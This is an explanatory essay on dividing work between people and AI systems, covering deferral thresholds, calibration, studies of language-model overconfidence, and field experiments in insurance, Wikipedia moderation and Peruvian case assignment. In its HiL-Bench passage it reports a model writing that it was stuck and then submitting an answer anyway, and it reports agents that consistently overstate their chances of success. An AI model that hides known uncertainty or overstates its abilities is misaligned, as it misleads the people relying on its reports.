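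The burden of choosing depends heavily on how often people have to do it. If the insurer's five clerks work 40 hours a week and settle 40 claims each, a claim takes an hour. Spending two minutes on each of the 1,000 claims to decide who should handle it would take 33 hours, about a sixth of the clerks' time, and people would settle 33 fewer claims. Telling the model to take all the windshield claims for the afternoon would take a few seconds. The operators in these experiments made broad choices like this, switching a whole function on or off, so the findings in favor of adaptable automation don't easily apply to choosing case by case. Unlike the argument from authority, this one depends on evidence about people's workload and attention. Researchers would have to measure whether a machine that allocated perfectly could still leave people less active and confident.

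### Whether people can learn to delegate

The last argument is that people delegate poorly because they lack information. In *Human Delegation Behavior in Human-AI Collaboration*, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2024) gave 240 Americans the age, education, occupation and working hours of 12 people and asked whether each earned more than $50,000 a year. For each person, participants chose whether their own answer or an AI's would count. One group got no further information. Another could look up how income varied with each attribute, a third how accurate the AI was for each attribute, and a fourth both.

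The income figures alone raised the share of correct answers by 1.7 percentage points over the group without help, and the AI's accuracy figures alone raised it by 2.5 points, but neither gain was statistically significant. Together they raised it by a statistically significant 7.2 points. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that people need to judge both their own ability and the AI's to delegate well, and that the income figures helped with the first and the accuracy figures with the second. People given both kinds of information delegated only about 0.7 more cases out of 12 than people given neither, so most of the improvement came from something other than delegating more. Some of it may have come from better answers on the cases people kept, since the income figures were also useful for the task itself. The extra information made the work more mentally demanding, and people working with the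 AI still did not outperform the AI alone.

The German estate agents in *Knowing (Not) to Know* improved more. Each had to predict the listing prices of four apartments, and a prediction within 10 percent counted as accurate. Agents who knew nothing about the AI's reasoning overestimated their own accuracy by 43.3 percentage points, while those who first saw how each feature affected the AI's predictions overestimated it by 29.3. The second group handed 54 percent of the apartments to the AI instead of 41 percent, and the average error of the combined predictions fell from €335,426 to €183,929. When agents had to choose before seeing an apartment's details, the explanation did not improve their own predictions, so it had apparently made them better at recognizing which apartments they would misprice.

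An ideal allocator would have had an average error of €92,450, so the explanation closed about 62 percent of the gap. But the AI alone had an average error of €113,524, so the agents would have done better to delegate every case to it. In the second experiment, on loans, the explanation raised accuracy from 63.2 to 66.0 percent. The AI alone got a little under 70 percent right, so the explanation closed at least two fifths of that gap. The explanation lowered people's confidence most on the loans that people usually misjudge, as it should, but it also lowered it somewhat on the loans they usually get right, which could lead some people to delegate cases they would have handled well.

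Spitzer and colleagues' combined information produced a gain of 7.2 percentage points, compared with 2.8 for the explanation in the loan task. A 7.2-point gain would cover a little over half of the 13-point gap between human and machine delegation in the first Fügener study, though the tasks differ too much for this to be more than a rough comparison. Information clearly helps, and the claim that people are incapable of delegating well looks wrong. But a good allocation should beat both parties working alone, and informed people did not beat the AI in any of these experiments.

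The estate agents had little room to improve on the AI, because even ideal allocation would have reduced its error by only 19 percent. In the first Fügener study, by contrast, ideal allocation was 13 points better than the AI alone. A fairer test would use a task like that one, give informed people and a calibrated router the same cases, and count the time people spend choosing. It should also include people who know their work well, since managers may have knowledge that no router has. If the router allocated perfectly, this argument would fail, since people could at best match it, and only by looking at every case.

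## The middle position: people set the policy, the machine routes each case

The clerks would need 33 hours a week to decide who should handle each of 1,000 claims. Under the middle position, people make only the general choices: the objective, how much weight to give each kind of error, the confidence the model needs to settle a case alone, the types of case it may never settle, and the share of its decisions that a person checks afterwards.

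Wikipedia handles some vandalism this way. Automoderator, a tool from the Wikimedia Foundation, estimates the probability that a new edit is vandalism and undoes the edit if that probability is above a threshold. Volunteers deal with the rest. Each community sets its own threshold, which Chris Albon of the foundation put at about 0.985 for the Turkish Wikipedia. According to a planning task on Wikimedia Phabricator, the foundation's public project tracker, the developers also expected communities to choose how often the tool could undo the same editor's edits.

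German law has allowed a similar arrangement for tax returns since 2017. *Artificial Intelligence and Taxation*, a chapter in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, explains that a risk management system picks out suspicious returns, which officials must check by hand. Tax offices may process low-risk returns fully automatically, which frees staff for the unusual ones, according to Legal 500's guide *Germany Tax Disputes* (2025). Wikipedia's administrators can see and change their threshold, whereas the German authorities keep the technical details of their system secret.

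### From the cost of an error to a threshold

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive the confidence threshold from two costs. Let c be the cost of having a person handle a case and w the cost of a wrong decision. If the model has probability p of being right, leaving the case to it costs (1 − p) × w on average. Handing the case over is cheaper when

p < 1 − c/w

If an error costs four times as much as a person's time, the threshold is 75 percent. The formula assumes that the model is calibrated and that the person is always right.

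Suppose each claim takes a clerk an hour, which costs the insurer $50. This week, the model has a 99 percent chance of being right on each of 600 claims, 93 percent on 200, 70 percent on 120 and 45 percent on 80. The table shows how the threshold and the clerks' workload depend on the cost of a wrong decision, first for clerks who never make mistakes and then for clerks who are right 90 percent of the time.

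| Cost of a wrong decision | Threshold, perfect clerks | Claims sent to clerks | Threshold, 90% accurate clerks | Claims sent to clerks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 50% | 80 | 40% | 0 |
| $200 | 75% | 200 | 65% | 80 |
| $1,000 | 95% | 400 | 85% | 200 |
| $10,000 | 99.5% | 1,000 | 89.5% | 200 |

If an error costs $1,000 and clerks make no mistakes, they should get 400 claims, twice as many as the five of them can handle. The insurer could hire five more clerks or lower the threshold to 93 percent, which amounts to valuing an error at no more than about $714. If it does neither, the clerks may depart from the threshold that the head of claims approved when they are busy. In the mathematical model in *Queue & AI* (2026), reviewers check fewer AI drafts as the queue grows, because time spent on one draft delays everything else.

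The clerks' accuracy matters just as much. When an error costs $10,000, the policy sends all 1,000 claims to the clerks if they are perfect, but only 200 if they are right 90 percent of the time, because the model is more accurate than they are on the other 800.

Some errors can also be worse than others. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, studied a model that uses weather and river flow to judge whether the Columbia River is warmer than 18°C on a given day. Water that warm can harm migrating salmon. They assumed that missing a warm day is 100 times as bad as having an expert review the prediction, and that a false alarm is three times as bad. Because a wrong prediction of a safe day means a missed warm day, an expert should check that prediction whenever its chance of error is above 1 percent, compared with 33 percent for a prediction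 of a warm day.

These weights were illustrative, so Yu and colleagues also varied them. As they raised the weight of a miss from the equivalent of 1 review to 500, the share of days sent to an expert rose from 1.7 to 44 percent. The river, the model and the data stayed the same, so a value judgment alone could multiply the human workload by 26.

### An experiment in fact-checking

I assumed the clerks' accuracy in the table, but a real policy needs evidence of how often people are right about the cases the machine would send them.

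*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025, revised August 2026) shows how to collect that evidence and turn it into a policy.

Their task is to decide whether a statement is true. The AI gives a probability x that it is, which Agarwal and colleagues first calibrate. An AI deciding alone calls a statement true if x is above 0.5, and it is right with probability max(x, 1 − x). That is 80 percent for x = 0.8 and 90 percent for x = 0.1. V(x) is the probability that a person gets the statement right after seeing x. The best policy leaves the case to the AI when

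V(x) < max(x, 1 − x)

and otherwise gives it to a person. This is the deferral rule again, except that the people have seen the AI's assessment.

V(x) can be the lower figure only if people make poor use of what the AI tells them. Someone who sees x = 0.9 can answer "true" and be right 90 percent of the time, and has no reason to answer anything else without better information. A perfectly rational person would therefore do at least as well as the AI on every case, so automation might save that person time but could not improve accuracy.

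In July 2024, Agarwal and colleagues had 1,501 Americans judge 30 statements each. The statements were based on Wikipedia, and OpenAI's GPT-4o assessed them without internet access. Participants could search the web and earned 35 cents per correct answer, plus a chance of winning $20 that rose with their accuracy. They were right 73.5 percent of the time, and would have been right 73.3 percent of the time if they had always followed the AI.

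These similar averages hide large differences. When the AI's estimate x was 0.5, no better than a coin toss, people were right 62 percent of the time. But when x was below 0.33 or above 0.69, people did worse than the AI, even though they could see its estimate. They trusted their own information too much. Of the statements they rated as certainly false, 29 percent were true. The best policy therefore sends people the cases between 0.33 and 0.69 and automates the rest.

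Agarwal and colleagues assumed that V depends only on the probability people see, regardless of which arrangement produced it. That assumption let them predict the accuracy of arrangements they had not yet tried. In September 2024, they tested five arrangements on 2,000 new participants. Each participant judged eight statements under every arrangement.

| Arrangement | Predicted accuracy | Second-stage accuracy |
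|---|---|---|
| AI settles confident cases, people see its assessment of the rest | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| AI settles confident cases, people judge the rest without its assessment | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| People judge everything and see the AI's assessment | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People judge everything and see one of three levels of AI assessment | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| People judge everything without the AI | 67.3% | 68.9% |

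All five results were within 1.6 percentage points of the predictions. (The 73.5 percent is the first-stage result itself.) The largest gap was for people working without the AI, who did better than predicted, probably because the statements the AI was confident about were also somewhat easier for people.

The best policy beat full automation by 1.6 points, so involving people helped. But showing them the AI's assessment of the cases they received added only 0.2 points, which could easily be chance. Nearly all the benefit came from sending each case to the right party. The policy also cut the average human time per statement to 20 seconds, from 45 when people judged every statement with the AI's help.

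### What a better model changes

Agarwal and colleagues then estimated how the results would change with GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model in mid-2026 that was given web search. They combined Sol's assessments of 5,000 statements with the V they had already measured, so they needed no new participants. Sol alone got 86.4 percent right. The share of cases that the best policy sends to people fell from 45.5 percent with GPT-4o to 13.9 percent, and the gain over full automation fell from 2.3 points to 0.4.

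People would therefore judge 139 of every 1,000 statements to get about four more right. At the first-stage average of 47 seconds per statement, each extra correct answer would take about 27 minutes of human work, compared with about 15 minutes under GPT-4o. Most of these 139 cases lie near the edges of the range, where people barely beat the AI, so a policy that took human time into account would automate many of them too.

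Even the 0.4 points may be optimistic, because the estimate assumes that people would do as well on Sol's uncertain cases as on GPT-4o's. A statement that leaves Sol unsure after a web search is probably also hard for a person with a search engine. Accuracy therefore no longer gives much reason to divide this kind of work between a frontier model and untrained people. The case for dividing it is stronger where people know things the model can't look up, or where they should decide for reasons other than accuracy. But having people judge every statement with Sol's assessment in front of them would reduce predicted accuracy to 83.0 percent, 3.4 points below Sol alone.

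### Judging a threshold without seeing the cases

The head of claims sees totals rather than individual claims, and the effects of a threshold are hard to foresee. *CRiDiT* (2026) describes a test system that steps in when two trust scores, logged while a person works with an AI, differ by more than a set threshold. The designers set the strictest threshold for a legal scenario because they considered it the riskiest. Yet that scenario triggered the system least often, on 64 percent of steps, compared with 69 percent for hiring and 82 percent for finance, because its gaps between scores were smaller.

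A trial run can reveal such surprises. *ClinGuard* (2026) sets out a procedure for clinical software that would work equally well in a claims office. The system first runs in "shadow mode", recording its decisions without acting on them, for at least a few hundred cases. People who did not write the rules then judge a sample that includes extra cases near the cutoff, and the person responsible picks a threshold and records the reasons. Automoderator has a similar log-only mode, described on Wikimedia Phabricator. Another page there advises administrators to start with a high threshold, such as 0.99, and lower it as they check for false positives.

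Wikipedia has an advantage here, because vandalism that the tool misses stays on a public page where a volunteer can find it. At the insurer, no clerk sees the claims that the model settles with high confidence. Customers may complain if it wrongly refuses their claims, but they probably won't if it overpays them. The insurer therefore needs to audit a random sample of these claims. The German tax rules require officials to review randomly selected returns in full, and also let them pull any return for review.

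Small audits reveal little, however. Suppose the model settles 800 claims a week and gets 20 wrong. A random check of 40 claims would take one clerk's whole week and find one error on average, but it would find none in about 36 percent of weeks. If the error rate doubled, the audit would still find no errors in about one week in eight. The head of claims would have to combine several weeks of audits to notice the change.

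### When the cases or the model change

A good threshold can become a bad one when the mix of cases changes. Suppose 5 percent of claims are fraudulent when the insurer sets its threshold at 80 percent, and a fraud ring later raises the share to 15 percent. If honest claims and fraudulent claims each look the same as before, a claim that used to have a 90 percent chance of being honest now has a 73 percent chance. A clerk should now see that claim, but the model still calculates 90 percent and settles it.

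*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes that calibration tends to worsen faster than accuracy when the mix of cases changes, so an insurer that monitored only accuracy could notice the problem late. The guide also cites work in which as few as 50 newly labeled cases restored most of the lost calibration. Fifty labels are easy to get for spam filtering, but the insurer could need a long time to establish the right answer to 50 disputed claims.

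Software can watch for such shifts but can miss subtle ones. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) therefore recommends treating an alarm as a reason to reassess the system, but not treating monitoring as proof that the original guarantees still hold.

Replacing the model can change the routing even more abruptly. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave eight language models decisions such as whether a hotel guest would cancel a booking. They told the models how accurate a simple prediction would be, and let them act on their own answer or hand the case to a person. GPT-5-mini handed over half of its cases when the stated accuracy was about 53 percent, while GPT-5-nano did so at 91 percent. Neither size nor model family predicted these hidden thresholds. An insurer that switched from one model to the other could send its clerks far more claims, even if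 its written routing policy stayed the same.

Writing the policy into the model's instructions helps only partly. When DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju stated that an error was four times as bad as handing over the case, the share of GPT-5-mini's choices that fitted the 75 percent threshold rose from 65 to 76 percent, and to 87 percent with more reasoning. For the smaller Qwen3.5-9B, the statement alone made almost no difference. The insurer would be safer if ordinary software compared the model's confidence with the threshold, though someone would still have to recalibrate that confidence for each new model.

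### When a fixed rule works better

A fixed rule, such as "every injury claim goes to a clerk", does not depend on the model's confidence, which is an advantage when that confidence is misleading. Yu and colleagues applied their Columbia River model to ten other river stations, where it was wrong on between 34 and 83 percent of days. A rule based on its confidence still sent only 8 to 36 percent of days to experts. A separate check, which measured how far conditions were from the training data, flagged every day at every station, so it was in effect a fixed rule that experts review everything at a new site. Sending every day to an expert was the cheapest policy at eight of the ten stations.

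The result depends on simulated experts who were never wrong and had unlimited time. Reviewing everything is also a stopgap, since an organization that keeps doing it gets little from its model. At the original station, where the model was right 93 percent of the time, routing by confidence cost less than half as much as reviewing every day.

Fixed rules are cruder than case-by-case routing because they treat every case in a category alike. In *Designing Algorithmic Delegates*, Greenwood, Levy and colleagues (2025) model people who have to delegate by category because they can't distinguish the cases within it. If a machine can distinguish them, routing each case separately should do better. But a fixed division lets the developer focus training on the cases the AI will handle. If travelers never let an AI agent book their business trips, its developer can make it better at personal travel,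 even if that makes it a worse travel agent overall.

A fixed rule doesn't necessarily create more work for people, either. *READY or Not* (2026) compared two policies for reviewing an AI's decisions on medical cases. One used only a confidence signal, and the other also sent people every case the AI classed as indeterminate. Across 496 variants, the policy with the fixed rule sent people 48.9 percent of cases on average, compared with 53.0 percent for the signal alone.

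A fixed rule can also guarantee that every claim involving a death goes to a person, however confident the model is. But the rule is only as reliable as the method used to identify those claims. A box on the claim form is easy to verify, but if the model identifies the claims, it still controls part of the allocation.

### Signs that human control is real

A head of claims who approves a threshold may have no more control than the supervisor who signs a routing list every morning. One test would be to ask the head of claims, before raising the threshold from 80 to 85 percent, to predict how many and what kinds of claims would move to the clerks. A run in log-only mode would show whether the prediction was right. A head of claims whose predictions were repeatedly far off would be choosing thresholds without knowing their effects.

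The insurer could also submit test claims after every model update, including claims for fatal accidents on which the model is very confident, and check that they reach a clerk. Its records should show that people changed the policy when audits or complaints revealed errors. Wikimedia Phabricator listed a goal for Automoderator that another editor should respond to 90 percent of false positive reports. Meeting a goal like that would be better evidence of control than having a settings page.

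People must also be able to do without the router. If the head of claims switches it off, 1,000 claims a week will go to five clerks who can settle only 200 of them.

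## Do AI systems know their own limits?

To divide work well, a router must accurately estimate when the machine will fail. The image classifier that outperformed people at delegating estimated this very well. Language models, which run the AI agents that now divide up work by themselves, have mostly estimated it badly.

### Calibration and discrimination

*Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) distinguishes calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy, from discrimination. A model discriminates well if it is more confident in its correct answers than in its wrong ones. The usual measure of discrimination, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 1 if confidence separates the two perfectly and 0.5 if confidence separates them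 no better than chance.

Routing depends on discrimination, which is a model's ability to report higher confidence when it is right than when it is wrong. Suppose the insurer can choose among three models that would each get 780 of 800 easier claims and 120 of 200 harder claims right. The clerks would get 170 of the 200 harder claims right, and 88 percent of a random sample of all claims. The models differ only in the confidence they report.

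| Confidence on easier claims | Confidence on harder claims | AUROC | Correct with an 80% threshold | Correct if clerks get the 200 least certain claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97.5% | 60% | 0.83 | 950 | 950 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.50 | 900 | 896 |
| 99% | 90% | 0.83 | 900 | 950 |

The second model is calibrated, since it reports 90 percent confidence on every claim and is right 90 percent of the time, but its confidence doesn't help the office choose which claims to send to the clerks. With an 80 percent threshold, the clerks receive no claims. If the office gives them a full week of work anyway, it has to pick claims at random, and the total falls slightly.

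The third model is overconfident, so under the same threshold it keeps 200 claims that it should hand over. But it still ranks the claims correctly, so the office could recover the lost accuracy by raising the threshold to 95 percent. No threshold would help with the second model. Overconfidence is the easier fault to correct, provided somebody has enough past results to notice it. But when an agent decides alone, halfway through a task, whether to hand it over, nobody is there to adjust its threshold.

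### How language models judge themselves

Every model that Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) tested in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* was overconfident. In their first experiment, models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families predicted whether they would solve each of 1,140 short Python tasks before trying it. Most were better than chance at distinguishing tasks they would solve from tasks they would fail. Newer and larger models were generally no better at predicting their success, except in the Claude family, where more capable models were less overconfident and seemed better at distinguishing the two kinds of task. Even so, most Claude models were worse at this distinction than several models from the other families.

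The second experiment attached money to the prediction. Barkan and colleagues offered each model a series of nine coding contracts, which paid a dollar for success and cost a dollar for failure. They chose the contracts so that the model could complete half of them on average. Accepting every contract would therefore earn nothing on average, while accepting only those it could complete would earn 50 cents per contract offered. After each attempt, the model learned whether it had succeeded. Over 512 such series, every model kept predicting success more than half the time.

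Some models still learned to make money. By the fifth offer, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half the contracts, and its profits rose even though it had not become better at telling which ones it could complete. It had in effect raised its threshold for accepting a contract. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behavior and roughly broke even. The models' choices were approximately rational given their own estimates, so their poor decisions came from inaccurate estimates.

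The third experiment is the most relevant to agents. Ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic worked on 499 software problems, with up to 70 tool calls per problem, and estimated their chance of success after every call. All the Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they worked. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model tested, became much less overconfident. The Sonnet models quickly gained confidence on the tasks they would go on to solve, then slowly gained confidence on the tasks they would fail. Their estimates would have been most useful for routing in the early steps. Models with built-in reasoning did no better than the rest.

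Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*. Some agents predicted a 77 percent success rate but achieved 22 percent. Estimates made before the work tended to distinguish successes from failures better than reviews made afterwards, and prompting the agents to look for bugs produced the best calibration. But asking agents for more self-assessment may lower their success rate. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), average success across five models fell from 28.6 to 27.0 percent when the researchers had agents report their uncertainty in more detail.

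These results don't show that people would divide the work better. Barkan and colleagues did not compare the models with people, and they cite research on trivia and hand-drawn pictures in which language models told their right answers from their wrong ones about as well as people did, or better. An AI system that judges its own abilities poorly can still assign work better than a person who judges them less accurately.

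### When people and AI disagree

A good average AUROC can also overstate how useful confidence is for routing, because the choice of who handles a case affects accuracy only when the human and the AI would answer differently. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied such disagreements in a quiz tournament where 23 experienced players teamed up with 16 AI agents built on older models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On one type of question, the players first agreed on their own answer and then saw the answers of two AI teammates, each with a confidence score and an explanation.

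When the players and the AI disagreed, decisions that the players based on the AI's confidence scores were right 52.3 percent of the time, about as often as chance, compared with 92.4 percent for decisions based on their own knowledge of the subject. The first figure rests on few cases, since players relied on confidence in only 2.2 percent of decisions. Scores from different agents were also hard to compare. When asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine, one agent answered carbon with 93 percent confidence, while another correctly answered nitrogen with 87 percent.

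The tournament also tested how well people delegate to AI. On a second type of question, an AI teammate could answer by itself unless the team had muted it. Eight of the nine teams scored more by muting than they would have by leaving the AI on, and teams captured 79 percent of the gain possible with perfect foresight. Only 9 percent of mutings came at the best moment. Still, the teams delegated far better than the online workers in the Fügener studies, perhaps because they knew the subject and could watch the AI make mistakes.

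### The models of autumn 2026

Some newer models underestimate their own accuracy. In *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?*, Kim and Moon (2026) asked models that can read images to predict their accuracy on 11 kinds of task, such as counting objects and reading charts. Of 26 open-weight models, 23 overestimated their accuracy. On average, the 26 models predicted 84 percent and achieved 72 percent. But Claude Sonnet 5.5 underestimated its accuracy by 18 percentage points and Gemini 3.8 Flash by 12. If models had to hand a task to a human whenever their predicted accuracy fell below a fixed threshold, models like these two would hand over work they could have done.

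A model can be well calibrated overall and still wrong about which tasks it does best. GPT-6.1 Terra predicted 86 percent accuracy overall and reached 87 percent. Its predicted accuracy was lowest for finding details in high-resolution images, but it was right 94 percent of the time on those tasks. A router that relied on these predictions would have sent people some of the work the model did best. The open models' predictions identified the harder of two kinds of task in only 52 percent of comparisons, and the more accurate models were no better at this.

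These results concern kinds of visual task, and a model might still judge individual cases well. Findings also depend on how researchers measure confidence. Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Metacognition in LLMs*, describe conflicting findings on whether language models can judge themselves. Steyvers and Peters report that the probabilities a model assigns to its words usually distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones better than the confidence it states. Kim and Moon found the same for their models' particular weaknesses, so the models contain some of the information missing from their stated predictions.

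### Training models to predict their own accuracy

If models lack self-knowledge because nobody trained them to have it, training might give it to them. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten small open models to predict their accuracy on multiple-choice questions about science, medicine and arithmetic. Before training, the models' stated confidence barely correlated with their accuracy (0.04). Afterwards, the correlation was 0.73, even on topics the researchers had kept out of the training data.

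The improvement had two sources. On questions close to the training data, the models had learned how accurate they were. On more distant questions, their predictions followed the consistency of their answers, meaning how strongly they favored one option over the others. Consistency often indicates accuracy, but not when a model reliably picks the same wrong answer. One model, trained and tested on different medical topics, greatly overestimated its accuracy on many questions of this kind. A claims model that always misread the same clause in an old policy would also overestimate its accuracy, and so would handle those claims itself instead of passing them to a person.

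Kim and Moon trained three models, each on its own past accuracy, and then tested them on new kinds of visual task. Before training, the models overestimated their accuracy by 13 to 16 points. Training brought their estimates within about 2 points of their actual accuracy, but they were still poor at telling which unfamiliar kinds of task were harder, picking the harder of two in only 48 to 68 percent of comparisons. Training on another model's accuracy worked about as well.

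### Whether agents ask for help

An agent can ask for help without a numerical estimate of its accuracy, and researchers can test whether it asks at the right moments. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed, blurred or contradicted three to five necessary pieces of information in each of 300 software and database tasks. For example, an agent might have to count "quick pit stops" in a racing database without a definition of quick. The agent could ask a simulated human colleague, who answered only questions that addressed a real gap.

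When given all the information, four models from early 2026 solved 67 to 91 percent of the tasks, depending on the model and the type of task. When they had to decide what to ask, they solved 1 to 39 percent. The GPT models seldom noticed that anything was missing. Claude Opus 4.6 noticed more often but did not always act on it, and in some failures it wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck, then submitted an answer anyway. Gemini 3.1 Pro asked many poorly targeted questions on the database tasks.

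Models have improved quickly since then. In a late 2026 ranking on the same benchmark, Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* page lists Claude Fable 5.2 at 77 percent, GPT-6 Astra at 65 percent and Claude Opus 5.5 at 59 percent, compared with 10 percent for GPT-5.4. Changes in testing may explain part of the rise, because the page lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 38 percent in the ranking but 24 percent in the accompanying text. But the gap between old and new models is too large for this to explain most of it.

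Training can also improve how models ask for help. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, for useful questions and penalized it for irrelevant ones. The model asked better questions and solved more tasks, and training on database tasks also improved its questions on software tasks. Noticing missing information may therefore carry over to new kinds of work more easily than knowing which tasks are hard.

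However, asking a question is different from handing over a case. An agent might ask the head of claims whether an old policy covers hail, get the right answer, and then settle the claim itself although a clerk would have done it better. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) proposes that a small model update its estimated chance of success as it works, and pass the task to a stronger model once the expected benefit exceeds the cost. In simulations, this rule failed when the estimates were badly calibrated, and it is unclear whether the signals from current language models are good enough.

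Unlike the insurer's clerks, the simulated colleague in HiL-Bench was always available. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) describes two coding agents that need the same person at the same time. One is building a daily sales report and needs to know which time zone defines a business day. It could ask, search for the answer or work on other parts of the report. The right choice depends partly on how urgently the other agent needs the person, so even an agent that knew its own limits perfectly couldn't decide alone.

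### A separate router

Poor self-knowledge is a strong objection to letting AI agents allocate their own work, but a weaker one to machine allocation in general, because a separate program can do the allocating. That program can learn from past results which cases an agent gets wrong.

Kim and Moon calculated what would happen if each model passed questions to a helper who was always right, starting with the kinds of task on which the model predicted it would do worst. On a scale where random order scores 0 and the best possible order scores 1, the open models' own predictions scored 0.02. Ordering the tasks by other models' accuracy scored 0.84, because tasks that are hard for one model are mostly hard for the rest. Training three of the models to predict their own accuracy raised their average score from 0.10 to 0.59, still well below the score from using other models' accuracy.

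The insurer would need past claims whose right decisions it knows, the model's decision on each, and the clerks' results on similar claims. Its ordinary records seldom include checks on the model's confident decisions, so clerks would have to settle a random sample again. If they checked 50 hail claims and found five errors, the model's true error rate on hail could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 22 percent. At an hour per claim, checking 50 claims of each of 20 kinds would take all five clerks five weeks.

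A router like this fails when past results don't predict new ones. Other models' results can't reveal a weakness that only the insurer's model has. The predictors that Yax and colleagues trained on past outcomes tracked accuracy only on questions similar to those in their training data. Replacing the model makes some of the records obsolete. Agents' work is even harder to route, because agents create new subtasks as they go, and the router may have no record of anything similar.

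Signals from the working model can fill some of these gaps. The probabilities that models assigned to their own answers on five questions of each kind gave some indication of their particular weaknesses for 23 of the 26 open models, without anyone having to know the right answers. But only two of the six commercial models that Kim and Moon tested provided these probabilities. The probabilities also can't be relied on to reveal an error that a model makes confidently every time. A separate router is therefore most promising for large numbers of similar cases, such as windshield claims, and least promising for long and varied assignments.

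### A test on long tasks

None of these studies compares an agent's decisions about what to hand over with those of people who know the work, on tasks that take hours or days. A good test would have a current agent and a skilled person separately complete the same 200 long tasks, so that researchers knew which did better on each. The agent, a group of experienced managers and a separate router would then each allocate the tasks under the same limit on human hours. The agent should also be able to hand over a task partway through. The human hours should include the time a person spends understanding or redoing the agent's work and the time managers spend allocating tasks.

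If the agent or the router did best, the case for machine allocation would extend well beyond image labels and short questions. If the managers did best, it would matter whether they had judged the agent's abilities better or had known something about the tasks that the agent couldn't see. At a day per task, the test would require 200 days of skilled human work before allocation began, and the results might not hold for the next model.

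## What human managers know that an algorithm does not

A supervisor who has worked with the same five clerks for years has soft information, meaning knowledge about workers and cases that is not recorded in the data. One clerk writes refusals that hold up when the customer complains. Another used to repair cars and can often tell from a photograph whether a dent fits the driver's story. A third has just lost a parent and shouldn't handle a fatal accident case this month. The online workers in the Fügener studies judged their own ability poorly, but a manager judges other people's ability, often from years of results.

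The value of this knowledge depends on the decision. For each kind of claim, a router needs one estimate of human accuracy to choose between the model and "a clerk", but five to choose among five clerks. With 20 kinds of claim, that is 100 estimates instead of 20, each based on few records. A clerk who settles 40 claims a week sees about two of each kind, so collecting 50 hail claims from one clerk would take 25 weeks. A temporary clerk on a six-month contract would leave at about the time the record became useful.

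Averages across workers can also hide which of them should do which task. Suppose 20 possibly staged collisions and 20 cracked windshields are left for two clerks, who can take 20 claims each. The senior clerk gets 90 percent of the collisions and 95 percent of the windshields right, and the junior clerk gets 60 and 90 percent right. If they split both kinds evenly, they will get 33.5 claims right on average. They will get 36 right if the senior clerk takes all the collisions, and 31 if the junior clerk takes them. A router that has only the two clerks' combined average accuracy on each kind of claim would predict 33.5 for all three arrangements.

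### The experiment in Peru

Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026), in *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, tested what happens when an algorithm takes over this kind of matching. Peru's environmental enforcement agency, OEFA, brings cases against companies suspected of breaking environmental rules. Its legal analysts draft the charges, then a report on the company's responsibility, and then the decision. A case expires if the decision comes more than nine months after the charges, or twelve with an extension. Team leaders used to hand out the cases as they saw fit, often unevenly. In 2023 the agency had a large backlog and hired dozens of temporary analysts. It hoped an algorithm would even out the workloads and save cases close to their deadlines. People handled every case in both arms of the experiment, so it tested only how to assign cases among people.

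The algorithm was a scheduling program that did not learn from the analysts' performance. Within each economic sector, it put the urgent cases in one pile and the rest in another, shuffled each pile and dealt the cases out evenly. For each analyst, it then selected the most valuable set of cases that would fit into the time available, using processing times that the agency had set for each sector and level of complexity. It also gave each case start and finish dates. The program did this for 100 shuffles, and the agency used the schedule with the most cases due to finish by the end of the year. The program therefore used a case's difficulty to plan how long it would take, but assigned cases to analysts at random.

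The program first drew up a list of cases for every analyst. The agency then erased the lists of a randomly chosen control group and asked managers to distribute those cases themselves. In the final sample, managers had assigned 572 cases to 39 analysts, and the algorithm had assigned 833 cases to 56 analysts. Both groups had about 15 cases per analyst and a similar share of complex ones.

By December 31, 2023, the analysts had finished 44.1 percent of the cases that managers assigned and 37.8 percent of those that the algorithm assigned. After adjusting for sector and for differences between the cases and analysts, Ferreira and Cermeño León estimate that assigning cases by algorithm lowered the rate of timely completion by 5.0 percentage points. The overall rate was 40.4 percent. They had registered the opposite prediction. They found no difference in fines or in the rate and results of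 appeals, but they could compare these only for cases that had progressed far enough.

The researchers also tested a milder use of the same program by showing its suggested completion dates on some cases and hiding them on others. The dates raised timely completion by about 4 points. Among cases on the same analyst's list, the gain was 5.3 points where managers had assigned the cases and 0.5 points where the algorithm had. The difference between the gains could easily be due to chance, so this is only weak evidence that the dates help more when managers assign the cases. Analysts may also have moved the dated cases ahead of the others without finishing more work overall.

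The main result isn't very secure either. The 5-point loss is significant only at the 10 percent level, and its margin of error runs from roughly no loss to a loss of ten points. Without the adjustments for cases and analysts, the estimate is 4.3 points and isn't significant even at that level. A test comparing the result with 1,000 random reassignments of the analysts to the two groups gave a p-value of 0.07. The agency also cancelled seven of the managers' 46 lists before work began, but only two of the algorithm's 58. And because the managers had fewer analysts than usual to consider, they may have matched cases more carefully than they could have for the whole department.

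### Why the managers did better

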